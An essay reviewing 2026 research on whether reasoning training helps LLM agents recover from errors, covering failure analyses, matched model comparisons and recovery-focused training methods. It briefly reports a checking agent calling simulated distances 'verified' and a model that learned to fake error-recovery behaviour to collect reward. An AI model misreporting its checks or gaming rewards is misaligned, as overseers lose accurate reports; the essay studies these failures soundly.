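Feedback helps only if the agent acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of which were answering research questions. In 68 of these runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. In one case, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

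An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the faulty belief or plan. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the same problem came back in another form.

These numbers overstate how often agent teams fail to use evidence and repair their errors, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs. A team that did both would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. A language model did all the annotation, and the researchers report no human check of its labels beyond a comparison with existing labels for where each run went wrong. Some of the failures also had little to do with the agents. In 26 of 58 runs by one system in the source collection, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and in nearly all of these the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.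 Despite these limitations, the study still shows that missing information was often not the problem.

Zhao and colleagues provide the missing comparison with successful runs. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. The comparison favours the successful runs, because in failed runs it counts only responses made before the error became irreversible. That left a median of one step after the decisive error, while a successful agent had the whole run in which to respond. Still, the result suggests that recovery depends on more than feedback, since agents in similar environments got similar signals and some made much better use of them.

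### Finding a mistake as a separate skill

Agents might overlook their mistakes because they are also doing the task. Rahman and colleagues tested error-finding separately by giving six leading models the complete records of failed runs and asking which step contained the first mistake. The highest accuracy was 26.8% on software runs and 32.3% on command-line runs. Accepting answers within three steps of the correct one raised the best scores to about 50%. Models also erred in opposite directions when judging whether a software run contained a mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the faulty runs, while about two in five of the runs that GPT-5.5 flagged were correct.

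Rahman and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Scout, for this purpose. Scout has 4 billion parameters and started as Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model. It first learned to imitate written analyses that agreed with the human labels for every step. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for judging steps correctly. On runs that contained mistakes, the main part of the reward was

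R = (share of correct steps accepted) × (share of wrong steps caught)

Multiplying the two shares matters because most steps are correct. A model that accepted every step would score 1 for accepting correct steps and 0 for catching wrong ones. Its average would be 0.5 even though it found no errors, but its product would be 0. A model that accepts 90% of the correct steps and catches 60% of the wrong ones scores 0.54.

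After this training, Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the leading models, even in scientific runs, a kind of task it had not trained on. Picking the attempt that Scout rated highest among several at the same task raised success on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% to 90.2%, and on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, from 75.6% to 78.0%. These gains came from choosing better runs, not from recovering from errors within a run.

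These results suggest that models can learn to find mistakes in long runs, but that general ability alone doesn't give them this skill. DeepSeek likewise had to train its model directly to find flaws in proofs. Scout's reasoning training may have helped, but evidently wasn't enough without labelled agent runs. Some of Scout's advantage may also come from learning the annotators' conventions for where a mistake begins, which the larger models had to guess from a short definition. Scout's success in the scientific runs makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

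Finding a mistake is also different from knowing how to fix it. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) gave models partly completed plans containing errors and scored their diagnoses and new plans separately. On the easier set of problems, GPT-5.2 had the highest diagnosis score of 17 model configurations, but ten of the others produced better new plans. Redundant tool calls, which do no visible damage, were among the hardest errors to diagnose, while wrong or missing parameters were easier. A language model did most of the scoring, and it agreed exactly with human graders about 81% of the time.

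### Where the decisive errors arise

In these studies, the best support for the argument comes from the causes of failure. For a larger benchmark, Qi and colleagues had annotators find the critical error in 486 failed runs and classify the phase in which it arose, such as planning, reasoning, acting, reading a result or verifying. Reasoning accounted for 60.7% of critical errors in customer-service tasks and 57.1% in long programming tasks. If most runs fail because of bad reasoning, better reasoning should save many of them.

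Other studies had similar findings. Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to misuse of information the agent already had, and only 32.8% to a lack of knowledge or skill. In one run, an agent tried to use sudo, a program that grants administrator rights, and got a message that the program could not be found. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder it needed, and created it in the wrong place. Rahman and colleagues found that reasoning and planning caused 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions were the most common kind overall, but they usually resulted from earlier problems.

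The label "reasoning" covers many kinds of error, though. An agent usually writes down its thoughts before it acts, so a wrong belief will often appear there first, whatever its source. Most of these errors also differ from algebra mistakes. In the programming tasks, 73.4% of critical errors conflicted with the task's instructions. In customer service, 52.4% did, and another 46.3% conflicted with something earlier in the run. To avoid such errors, an agent has to compare its next action with a requirement it may have read a hundred steps earlier. Mathematics gives a model some practice at this, since a solution has to satisfy the problem's conditions, but those conditions usually fit into a few lines.

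More importantly, better reasoning may simply prevent these errors, which would lengthen runs without improving recovery.

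## Comparing reasoning models with otherwise similar models

To separate recovery from prevention, researchers would ideally compare two agents that differ only in their reasoning. Much of the evidence instead compares an older model with a newer one. Kwa and colleagues relied on such a comparison when they attributed longer time horizons partly to a better ability to adapt to mistakes. They read 31 failed runs by an agent using GPT-4 1106, a 2023 model without reasoning training, and 32 by an agent using the reasoning model o1. They gave each run one main cause of failure:

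| Cause of failure | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repeating a failed action accounts for 39% of the GPT-4 failures and 6% of the o1 failures. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even in samples this small, but it could have several causes besides reasoning training.

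The two agents ran in different harnesses. The GPT-4 agent proposed one command at a time. The o1 agent proposed six at a time, three that followed a plan and three that deliberately ignored it. It then scored all six and ran the best. An agent that always has six varied options is less likely to repeat a command that has just failed, whatever model it uses. METR built the second harness because o1 and its preview version seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback from the environment. This is some evidence against the idea that backtracking and self-checking in reasoning also drive error recovery in agents, since responding to feedback is a large part of error recovery.

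The timing also doesn't fit well with the idea that backtracking and self-checking in reasoning drive error recovery. Kwa and colleagues date the improvement in recovering from mistakes to GPT-4o, which came out before o1 and was not a reasoning model. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also not a reasoning model, put code in the wrong place, failed several times to fix this with an editing command, and finally rewrote the whole file.

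The o1 agent's failures were also on harder tasks, because it solved more of the easy ones. Half of its failures were classified as early abandonment, which includes submitting a solution without checking it. If reasoning training had given o1 a general habit of checking its work, this kind of failure should have become rare.

### What a matched pair holds constant

Comparing a matched pair removes many of these differences. Some developers release two models built from the same base, one trained to reason at length and one trained to answer directly. Others release a single model with a switch that turns its long chain of thought on or off.

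A reasoning model and an otherwise similar model share their pretraining but differ in everything the developer did afterwards, and that usually includes more than reinforcement learning. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) examined two versions of the open model OLMo-3 before either had gone through reinforcement learning. The version trained to imitate examples of long reasoning corrected itself in 34.5% of its answers, compared with 1.0% for the other version. A difference between the finished models could therefore come from the examples they imitated rather than from reinforcement learning.

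Turning a model's reasoning on or off leaves its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged, so both arms of the comparison have had the same training. The comparison measures what thinking at length adds during the run, but not everything the training did. Suppose reasoning training taught a model to rerun the tests after every edit, and the model does this even with its chain of thought off. The comparison would show no benefit from this habit, even though the training had improved recovery.

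Both designs can also give misleading results because of the harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent that used Qwen3.6-27B to extract information from datasheets. With reasoning on, 17 of 75 attempts ended in an error because the model planned its final tool call in its chain of thought and then ended its turn without making the call. With reasoning off, this kind of error occurred in 1 of 75 attempts. A simple comparison of success rates would count these errors against reasoning, although they arise from how the harness handles the model's output.

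*SHERLOC* (2026) presents a system for locating the code responsible for a bug. With a thinking version of Qwen3-30B, the system found 74.0% of the relevant locations, compared with 10.2% for the non-thinking version. But 87% of the non-thinking version's attempts produced no valid output. The researchers conclude that the model needs extended reasoning to keep working with its tools over many turns. If so, reasoning matters a great deal for autonomy, but the 64-point gap is almost no evidence of whether either model can recover from a mistake.

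### A running sum with planted mistakes

Sinha and colleagues, who derived the compounding formula, compared models on a task that needs almost no planning or knowledge. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, it receives one word and adds that word's number to a running total. If the first word is "river", worth 12, and the second is "table", worth −30, the correct total is 12 after the first turn and −18 after the second.

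Without a chain of thought, most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main test had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

To find out why accuracy declined over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with planted ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy dropped somewhat even when all the planted answers were right, so a long context causes some of the decline. It dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose, which is called the self-conditioning effect. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose.

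The accuracy of Qwen3 models with thinking switched on stayed about the same at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the context was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues read the thinking models' chains of thought and found that they did not refer back to earlier answers, which suggests that the models were not noticing and correcting their earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the result. One is that the harness deleted the chain of thought from each previous turn, so the model thought about every new turn independently. The other is that reinforcement learning makes a model focus less on continuing the pattern in its context and more on getting the task right.

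Models without thinking also improved when the harness removed most of the history and kept only the latest turns. That can't have taught them to detect errors; it just left fewer errors in view. (It works here because the latest total is all the model needs. An agent that forgot its earlier steps would often lose something important.)

Asking models directly to check their work helped much less. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total before each new turn and recalculate it if necessary. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Gemma 3 models with an ordinary chain of thought did better at first, but the checks were so long that the models ran out of context sooner.

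The scoring also limits what the experiment can show about recovery, because a turn counts as right if the model updates the total correctly, even if the previous total was wrong. The score therefore measures whether old errors lead to new ones, not whether the model repairs the old ones. In the detection-and-repair formula, the result is evidence of a lower error rate e after a mistake, not of a higher share of errors repaired.

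Preventing further errors could still help agents a lot. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to do.

### Starting afresh

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested more directly whether the benefit comes from reasoning afresh at each step. Their agent has to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching locked ones. It sees at the start which files are locked, and later gets messages when a file's lock changes. These messages don't include the lock's new state, so the agent has to work it out from the history.

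With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file. With reasoning on, it did so in 1.4–2.3%, even when the harness deleted each chain of thought before the next step. Writing new reasoning at each step lowered the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points, and keeping the old reasoning as well lowered it by only another 0.5. Replacing the reasoning with filler text, or even with an accurate table of the locks, did not give the same benefit.

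Mouseli and Moayedi also looked at what happens when an earlier conclusion goes out of date. In 75 cases, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a new message then announced a change that locked it. Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 31 cases with reasoning off and in 21 with reasoning on. In all 21, the file's lock had also changed earlier in the run, and the model wrongly concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. In a repeated test, these errors fell from 26 to 13 when the researchers numbered the announcements and explained that each was a separate event.

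An agent that works everything out again can correct a false belief without noticing that it was false. Reasoning seems to provide this useful kind of recovery, but only if the relevant history is still available.

Discarding earlier reasoning is also less helpful in longer tasks. When Mouseli and Moayedi doubled the length of the task to 16 turns, keeping the full reasoning from earlier turns lowered violations from 4.6% to 1.7%. Similarly, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of models built for agent work, says the models did better on agent benchmarks when the harness kept their earlier chains of thought, especially in software engineering and long web searches. An agent that has spent an hour ruling out explanations for a bug would waste much of that work if it started again at every step.

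Trying again also helps less if the new attempt repeats the same mistake. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled many answers to the same questions from the same models with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. The study used single questions, not agent tasks, but its results suggest that reasoning could make errors rarer while making the remaining ones harder to correct by trying again.

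### When the model has to look at the failed attempt

Unlike a model doing the running-sum task, an agent often can't ignore its earlier answers, because it needs a record of what it has already tried. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed solutions to a problem, told them to verify each one, and asked for a new solution. Strong open models solved these problems only some of the time.

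Most of the models did worse with failed solutions in the context than with none. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the Game of 24, a game like Countdown in which the target is always 24, fell from 78.5% to 43.4% with one failed solution and to 25.5% with two. So the same family of models that resisted wrong running totals was badly affected by wrong solutions. Unlike a wrong total, a wrong solution contains a plausible approach that the model may follow. Cheng and colleagues found that the new solutions in the Game of 24 resembled the failed ones in structure, even when the model was not copying them.

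Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't remove the effect. In attempts where a model had itself correctly judged the solution to be wrong, the Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than from a clean start, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse. An agent can therefore detect a mistake and still fail to recover from it, so detection alone may not raise dr by much.

Cheng and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start from scratch whenever it judged a solution to be wrong. On hard AIME 2024 problems with one failed solution in the context, this raised its accuracy from 17.5% to 40.6%. Before the training, its accuracy with no failed solution in the context was 51.9%. The training also made the model worse at using correct solutions. Deciding when to discard earlier work seems to be a separate skill, which the model's earlier reasoning training had not taught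 it well.

The strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had much less trouble, losing at most about six percentage points on any of the four competition sets and sometimes nothing. They were already close to perfect on some of these problems, but the small drops are a reason not to assume that the leading models of late 2026 share the weaknesses of small open models.

### Faults in an agent's tools

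None of these experiments required an agent to deal with a tool that had failed. Kraishan tested this in the experiment with simulated tools, and the six models formed three matched pairs: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. The 1,920 trials included four types of fault:

- a tool timed out;
- a tool became unavailable;
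- a tool rejected a call as if one of its parameters had been renamed;
- a tool returned a plausible but wrong value.

Agents missed the wrong value far more often than the other faults, and it was the only one that came without an error message. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness. Recovery fell by around 37% when failures were implicit, which they attribute to agents trusting corrupted results too much.

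If reasoning training taught a general habit of checking, the reasoning models should have noticed more of the faults. They noticed fewer:

| Share of trials with a fault | Claude | DeepSeek | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a problem, reasoning | 82.0% | 78.6% | 67.5% |
| Reported a problem, direct | 88.2% | 82.5% | 84.0% |
| Changed the next action, reasoning | 75.2% | 74.6% | 92.6% |
| Changed the next action, direct | 70.8% | 65.9% | 74.8% |
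| Recovered, reasoning | 66.5% | 38.9% | 44.2% |
| Recovered, direct | 68.3% | 42.1% | 46.6% |

Across all three pairs, the reasoning models reported a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. They recovered 2.4 points less often, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

This is the most direct evidence against the argument among the matched comparisons, but each of the three measures has a weakness. A language model judged detection from the tool's result and what the agent said next, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as having missed it. This could penalise reasoning models in particular, if they work out what to do in their chain of thought and then do it without comment.

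The measure of changed actions doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. After a timeout, the best response is often to make the same call again, which counts as no change. An agent that misses a wrong value and goes on to the next step counts as having changed its action. The extra 10.4 points therefore don't show that reasoning models were better at planning a way around a fault.

A run counted as a recovery if it left the environment in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. This measure is noisy, because two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Only the unavailable tool clearly lowered the rate of matching states, to 39.9%. The other three faults left it at about 60%, so they did little lasting damage for a better model to repair. The data are also compatible with reasoning models recovering anywhere from 9.3 percentage points less often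 to 4.5 points more often than otherwise similar models.

Three pairs are also too few to establish what reasoning models do in general, and only the Qwen3 pair showed a clear difference in both reporting problems and changing actions. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran. The reasoning models were limited to 2,048 tokens for thinking, and 27% of all trials ended because the agent reached the limit of 15 tool calls. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. Kraishan's results therefore don't show that reasoning makes agents worse at noticing faults, but they make it hard to believe that reasoning training gave these models a large general advantage in recovery.

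### Where reasoning helps and where it doesn't

These studies conflict less once we separate detection, change of plan and repair. Tsui's experiments with planted errors showed that reasoning models are much better at detecting errors in their own text, but the faults in Kraishan's study were in the output of tools. To notice that a fuel gauge shows an impossible level, an agent has to compare the reading with what it knows about the tank, and rereading its own reasoning doesn't help. Reasoning training may make models better at checking their own work without much changing how well they check other sources.

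The evidence on changing plans is more consistent. The o1 agent rarely repeated failed actions, and Kraishan's reasoning models changed their next action more often. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), which tests whether agents report their progress correctly during a task, found something similar when it switched thinking on and off. In one system, turning thinking on reduced the share of silent omissions from 36.9% to 20.6% but raised the share of divergent actions from 21.4% to 39.7%. The total of the two hardly changed, so the agent acted more often but wasn't right more often. In one system, false alarms also rose by 12.3 points. But these models thought very briefly, averaging 114 to 218 characters in the systems where the researchers could verify it, so longer thinking might have had a different effect.

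Repair depends heavily on the task. Outside agent work, Nyandwi and colleagues measured how often matched models reached the right answer despite at least one flaw in their reasoning:

| Set of problems | Thinking models | Direct models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| VisualPuzzles (visual puzzles) | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (specialist knowledge) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
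| MMMU (specialist knowledge with images) | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 (logical arguments) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

Thinking models recovered from flaws more than twice as often as the direct models on three sets, about equally often on two, and less than half as often on one. On the two sets with similar recovery rates, the thinking models still did better overall because they made fewer logical errors. On MMLU-Pro, they made more logical errors than the direct models (in 51.1% of answers against 41.4%) but recovered from flaws more often. Reasoning can therefore raise accuracy by preventing errors on one task and by helping the model recover from them on another.

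These recovery rates probably overstate somewhat how often models correct their errors. The list of flaws includes lucky guesses, in which the model reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning, so these count as recoveries even though the model corrected nothing. But flawed answers that contained a self-correction were right more often than those without one, by 39 percentage points, so at least some of the recovery seems to be real.

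Agents benefit less from feedback than these results might suggest. In *CCTU*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine leading models, with thinking on and off, on tasks with strict rules, such as a limit on the number of tool calls or a required order for them. Whenever a model broke a rule, it received detailed feedback on what was wrong, so it didn't have to detect the error itself. The models still had limited success in correcting themselves, and none completed more than 20% of the tasks while following all the rules, with thinking on or off. Some violations may have been impossible to repair, since an agent that has used up its tool calls can't get them back.

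Most matched comparisons of 2026 models involve small open ones, such as Qwen3.5-9B, in which Mouseli and Moayedi found the same pattern as in Qwen3-8B. The strongest models are harder to study this way. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* excludes GPT-5.5 from its conclusions because the model's reasoning is hidden, so the researchers couldn't verify that the switch had changed anything. Even a reliable switch couldn't test the training claim, because that requires comparing an agent's recovery before and after reasoning training.

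## Testing whether recovery must be trained separately for agents

To test the claim that training on reasoning also improves error recovery in agents, researchers need to train copies of the same model in different ways. Comparing released models helps little, because developers now train most of them on both reasoning and agent tasks.

### An experiment that would settle it

The test starts with three copies of one model, each given the same brief training in writing tool calls. One copy then gets no further training, one gets reinforcement learning on mathematics without tools, and one gets reinforcement learning on agent tasks. Without the shared training, the mathematics copy might fail only because it formats its tool calls wrongly, as DeepSeek-R1 sometimes did.

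Matching the compute is awkward because agent runs are usually much longer than solutions to mathematics problems. The agent copy trains on far more text if the number of updates is equal, and makes far fewer attempts if the amount of text is equal. It would be safest to run the experiment both ways and trust only the results that appear in both.

The researchers then stop some saved agent runs partway, replace the last action with a wrong one, and let each copy continue from the same files and history. Some of the errors should trigger an error message and others should not. For each interrupted run, the researchers should also include a control run that continues from the correct action. The control runs show how well a copy does when there is nothing to repair, and how often it tries to fix work that was already correct. The saved runs should come equally from all three copies, because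 some models, such as QwQ, recover much worse from text that another model wrote.

Detection can be scored from the chain of thought and the next few actions, and repair by checking whether the damage is gone. Suppose the copies then finish their tasks this often (the figures are invented):

| Copy | No planted error | Planted error | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40% | 16% | 40% |
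| Mathematics | 55% | 22% | 40% |
| Agent tasks | 55% | 44% | 80% |

In this case, training on mathematics made the model a better agent but no better at recovery. Taken alone, the rise from 16% to 22% on tasks with planted errors could be mistaken for better recovery. If the copy trained on mathematics had finished 40% of those tasks, it would have kept 73% of its success, and the training claim would have strong support.

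### Half of the experiment

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the agent half of this test in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*. They trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks and compared it with the original model. In each of many saved situations, they sampled 16 next actions from each model and scored them. For FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into a hole, they calculated exactly how good each move was. For a programming task, they ran the code against tests.

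In ordinary situations the trained model was, if anything, slightly worse, choosing the better action in 42.8% of the FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of the programming ones. After a planted wrong action, it chose the better next action in 65.7% of the FrozenLake situations and 67.3% of the programming ones. It also finished more tasks when starting from the same positions after a wrong action, 51.3% compared with 38.6% in FrozenLake and 38.5% compared with 22.9% in programming.

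In the programming task, the average quality of single steps fell during training while success on whole tasks rose. The model seems to have learned to recover from errors but little about preventing them, which is surprising because the obvious way to improve an agent is to reduce its errors. The trained model therefore needs enough turns to correct its mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few turns per task, its lead shrank, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed.

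The study included no copy trained only on mathematics, so it can't show whether mathematics would have had the same effect. But the standard release of Qwen3-4B can already reason at length. If the study started from that release, agent practice improved recovery a good deal beyond whatever the model had already learned about checking its work.

*ReflectPO* reports a conflicting result. In a preliminary test, a judge model found errors in about 84% of ordinary runs by Qwen3-8B on two sets of tool-use tasks. Qwen3-8B later repaired only 18.7% of its wrong steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning on agent tasks then made errors rarer but left the share repaired roughly unchanged.

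The error depth hypothesis could reconcile the two results, because ReflectPO's test used errors that the models made naturally. If the remaining errors are harder, a model can get better at repair while still repairing the same share of its errors. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by planting errors, which makes their comparison fairer. However, their tasks were simpler, and the two studies used different training algorithms and model sizes.

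Existing studies cover the reasoning half of the experiment less well. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with and without coding tools on the same base models, but its scores are for mathematics and don't measure recovery. In *Reasoning Curriculum*, Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics first and then on a mixture that included code, logic puzzles and tables. After the mathematics stage alone, scores fell on code and on predicting what programs do. After the mixed stage, both models did better than versions that had skipped the mathematics reinforcement learning, and they generally verified and backtracked more often outside mathematics.

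None of those tasks involved an agent, but the pattern suggests that training on mathematics might do little for recovery directly and still prepare a model to learn it faster from agent practice. The three-copy design would miss this effect, so the researchers would need a fourth copy that trains on mathematics first and then on agent tasks, with the same total compute as the agent copy.

### Countdown again, with a search engine

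Search agents are the best parallel to the experiments on the number game Countdown, where Llama improved much more after seeing examples of backtracking. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them*, began with 500 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B had not. Language models compared the two models' runs on each question and identified four behaviours associated with success: verifying information across sources, judging how authoritative a source is, changing the search strategy in response to results, and recovering from errors. In their example of error recovery, an agent notices that it has added an unrelated singer's name to its search and removes the name.

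Jin and colleagues then trained small models to imitate Gemini runs that showed all four behaviours, a step they call behaviour priming, and followed it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Other copies imitated randomly chosen runs, or runs with correct answers, or went straight to reinforcement learning. Qwen3-1.7B had these average scores on three sets of web tasks:

| Runs imitated first | Before reinforcement learning | After |
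|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 13.9 |
| Random | 12.5 | 18.4 |
| Correct answer | 12.6 | 20.0 |
| All four behaviours | 11.8 | 22.3 |
| All four, correct answer | 11.3 | 23.6 |
| All four, wrong answer | 9.3 | 23.5 |

The 37.2% relative gain over direct reinforcement learning reported in the abstract is for Llama-3.2-3B, whose score rose from 14.5 to 19.9. Qwen gained about 60%. Much of Qwen's gain came from imitating a stronger model, since training on runs chosen only for their correct answers already brought it to 20.0. Selecting runs for their behaviours added another 2.3 points.

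Examples with wrong answers worked as well as examples with right ones, as in Countdown. The models that skipped priming did not develop the behaviours on their own. The share of Qwen's runs showing error recovery fell from 39.7% to 11.2% during direct reinforcement learning. Some of this drop could be harmless, because a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer to recover from, but source evaluation and verification also became rarer.

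Jin and colleagues also tried rewarding the behaviours directly, adding 0.1 to the reward for each kind that appeared in a run. Error recovery then appeared in 86.5% of runs, but the model had apparently learned to look as if it were recovering. Its score on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, was 7.8%, compared with 16.3% under the ordinary reward.

Reinforcement learning therefore behaves similarly in mathematics and search. It strengthens useful habits that a model already has, and a few thousand examples can supply habits that it lacks. But the models learned to recover in searches by imitating searches, not by transferring habits from mathematics. To test for transfer, researchers could prime a model with backtracking in mathematics, give it the same reinforcement learning on search, and see whether it performs as well as the model primed on searches.

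There is a hint that recovery in mathematics doesn't carry over to agents. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, almost always recovered from Li and Goyal's interruptions in mathematics, but it became a weak search agent with little error recovery. The two measures are very different, though, and the model may have lacked the knowledge to search well.

The search experiment also lacks a control from the Countdown experiment, in which Gandhi and colleagues used placeholder text to show that longer examples alone didn't help. In the search experiment, the runs chosen for all four behaviours averaged 6.8 steps, compared with 3.9 for the runs chosen for correct answers, so Qwen may have learned partly that continuing to search helps.

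### Turning a failed call into practice

If ordinary training does not reliably teach recovery, researchers can make recovery the exercise. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, do this by extending the group method described earlier, in which a model learns from the differences between its attempts at one problem. Suppose the model has to set the status of a support ticket to OPEN. Training then goes like this:

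1. The model makes eight attempts at the request. If all eight set the status to "active", they all get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. (The real reward also depends on format and length, so exact ties are less common than in this example.)
2. The training software flags the failed calls. A badly formatted call gets a standard error message. For a well-formed but wrong call, a second model compares the call with the right one and writes a message of the kind a real tool might return. This "error simulator" is a version of Qwen3-32B that the researchers trained on about 2,000 examples.
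3. The software joins the request, the failed call and the message into a new starting point. It uses the newest failures first, so that the model practises on mistakes it still makes.
4. The model makes a new group of attempts from that point. Suppose three of the eight are now right. With a reward of 1 for a right call and 0 for a wrong one, the right calls have an advantage of about +1.29 and the wrong ones about −0.77. The update strengthens whatever the model did to make use of the message.

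In step 4, a request that taught the model nothing in step 1 teaches it what to do after an error.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on BFCL, a benchmark in which agents call tools over several turns and can retry after an error. Qwen3-8B reached an overall accuracy of 46.75% with the method, compared with 42.75% after ordinary group training. They also measured recovery separately from prevention, which few such studies do. The rate of success after at least one error rose by 5.7 percentage points, and the rate of success without any error rose by 1.75 points.

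The controls are also good. Practising on failures takes extra updates, so they gave ordinary training the same total number. With 432 updates each, practising on failures scored 46.75% and ordinary training scored 41.75%. They also replaced the simulator's messages with a fixed instruction to check the format, function name and parameters. Accuracy was then 44.0%, so a little under a third of the gain came from practising after a failure with no specific help.

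The rest depended on messages from a simulator that had been given the right answer. Human raters judged that 96% of a sample of messages did not reveal it, but one of the paper's examples of an acceptable message, that the status parameter "expects value OPEN", comes very close to doing so. Real tools sometimes return messages like that, but an agent trained on them may do worse with a tool that returns only "invalid request".

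In one file-management task, the original model repeated invalid commands until the conversation broke down. The model with ordinary training detected a problem but then made up a parameter. The model trained on its failures ran a search command to locate the files, then tried again. The failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied often lacked this kind of diagnosis.

### Hints that disappear

An agent trained this way still needs a message to alert it to an error, whereas *ReflectPO* tries to teach a model to notice errors itself. It looks for points where attempts at the same task diverged and ended with different rewards, and for loops where an attempt returned to an earlier situation. A stronger model writes a hint about what to reconsider, the software restores the environment to a saved point, and the agent continues from there with the hint. The software deletes the hint before updating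 the model, so the model learns to make the repair without being told.

Recovery improved only slightly for Qwen3-8B, with the share of wrong steps repaired rising 2.49 percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning. Under the detection-and-repair formula, a rise from about 18.7% to 21.2% would lengthen runs by only about 3%. The average task score rose more, from 41.3 to 45.4, and errors also became rarer, so preventing errors probably accounts for much of the improvement.

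ReflectPO's comparison also included Fission-GRPO, which raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 39.6 to 42.0 but lowered Qwen3-4B's from 33.2 to 32.0. Methods in this field often do worse when competitors test them, and the training data differed. Even so, the gain's dependence on the set-up is a reason not to expect an improvement of a few points to carry over to other models.

*Counterfactual Distillation* (Ge, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also removes the hint, but it trains the model mainly to avoid mistakes. The agent reviews its own run, picks the step where it went wrong and writes down a lesson. The software returns it to that step, where it chooses again with the lesson in view. The model is then trained to choose the revised action without the lesson, from the original history up to that step, before the mistake has happened. One variant also trains the model on reviews that led to success,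 which is closer to teaching detection. The method raised the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts by up to 14 percentage points over the original model. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which pushed boxes can get permanently stuck, it raised success on a single attempt by 8 points over longer ordinary training. Ge and colleagues did not score recovery separately, so these gains can't be counted as evidence of better recovery.

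*PALADIN* (2025) instead trains agents on runs that include annotated recoveries from tool failures. One of its four comparison agents was trained on a large collection of successful runs. This made it effective when tools worked but unable to recover when they failed, much like the imitator in Wei and Kim's maze.

### Recovery from outside the model

A developer can also improve recovery without training the model. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a software layer that saves the agent's context and working files at every step. When the agent decides it is stuck, it picks an earlier point and writes a note about what it has learned. The software then restores the files and context to that point and adds the note.

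One agent had to repair a software library and catalogue some image files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. It ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting, and the program overwrote all six with valid images. Without rewinding, the agent made new malformed files, but it failed because they didn't match the originals. Starting over with notes from earlier attempts, it failed 26 times in various ways. With rewinding, it went back to just before the cataloguing, kept its repairs to the library, and finished the task.

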